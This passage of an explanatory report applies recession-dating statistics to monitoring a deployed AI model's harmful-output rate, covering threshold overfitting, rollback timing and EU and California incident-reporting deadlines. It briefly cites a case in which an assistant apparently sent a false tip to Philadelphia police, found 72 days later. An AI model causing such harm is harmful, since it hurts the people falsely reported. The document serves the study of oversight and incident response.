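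With 10.9 million candidate rules and only 12 recessions, some will fit the past perfectly by luck. Sikand and Zhang therefore repeated the selection with less data and tested the chosen rules on later years.

| Data used to choose the rules | Recessions in the test period | Detected | False positives | Average timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2014 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 month after the start |
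| Up to the end of 2004 | 2 | 2 | 4 | About 5 months before the start |

The rule chosen in 2004 had a perfect record on the ten earlier recessions. Over the next 21 years, four of its six signals were wrong. A user who assumed from the earlier record that p was close to 100% would have acted on signals that were right a third of the time. At the assistant's costs, a p of one third would still justify a rollback if the wait were 14 days, but not if it were five.

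Sikand and Zhang suggest that recessions before 2005 may have differed from later ones. They stopped testing earlier cut-off dates after this result, so their study does not show how often such failures occur.

### What carries over to AI models

The statistical side of recession dating transfers well. In the units used for CUSUM, one quarter's GDP growth provides about 1.3 units of information about whether the economy is in recession, almost the same as one day of confirmed cases provides about whether the assistant's harmful rate has tripled. Waiting for one more day of labels should therefore bring an improvement similar to the one Chauvet and Hamilton found from waiting for one more quarter of GDP. For a smaller shift, such as a 50% rise, the operators would need about 12 more days of labels for the same gain.

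The tests on original data also apply to an operator who chooses a threshold by trying thousands of settings on a handful of past shifts, much as Sikand and Zhang did. That operator should expect more false alarms in use than in the test. The problem is probably worse for AI models, because suppliers replace them several times a year, while the rule chosen in 2004 failed in an economy that changed much more slowly.

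Economists' experience with recessions is less useful for deciding when to act. Declaring a recession does not end it, so the announcement leaves later evidence largely unaffected. Rolling back a model ends the suspected shift and stops new cases that could confirm it. Waiting is also more harmful with models, because a faulty version usually keeps doing harm until someone replaces it, whereas recessions end without anyone repairing a fault.

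None of these studies estimates how much harm a false alarm or a late one does. Chauvet and Hamilton chose a 65% threshold because some conservatism seemed prudent. Sikand and Zhang give a formula that weighs average delay against consistency, but they do not know what weight policymakers would choose, so they limit the variation in timing instead. Operators therefore cannot take a threshold from these studies and have to estimate C, L and d themselves.

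### Legal deadlines for reporting

Telling a regulator about a suspected incident is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, so the act-or-wait rule requires less evidence for it. Two laws set reporting deadlines that can pass before an investigation is complete.

In the European Union, the AI Act's *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at 2 to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline is counted from the day the provider or the system's user becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The European Commission's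 *AI Act* (2025), a notice on draft guidance, lists early detection of risks and quick action among the rule's aims.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
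|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
| Longest deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report |

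SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The European dates are less clear. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit-assessment tools, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The article does not mention incident reports for these systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which contains the reporting duty. Providers would be unwise to assume without legal advice that this duty was postponed too.

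The separate reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models keep their original timetable. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also receive serious-incident reports.

Confirmation takes 14 days, so if the deadlines ran from the moment the classifier flagged a task, the final label would arrive one day before a 15-day deadline and 12 days after a two-day one. But if every flag counted as awareness, the stronger classifier would trigger almost two reports a day in normal operation, and more than half would be wrong. It would fit the deadlines better to have a reviewer quickly read each flagged task and to file a provisional report if the reviewer finds serious harm.

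Neither deadline requires a company to look for incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a 15-day deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that time, even if either law had covered the tip. Both rules also concern individual incidents. If the assistant's harmful rate tripled but no single case was serious enough to report, the operators could know about the shift for months without missing a deadline.
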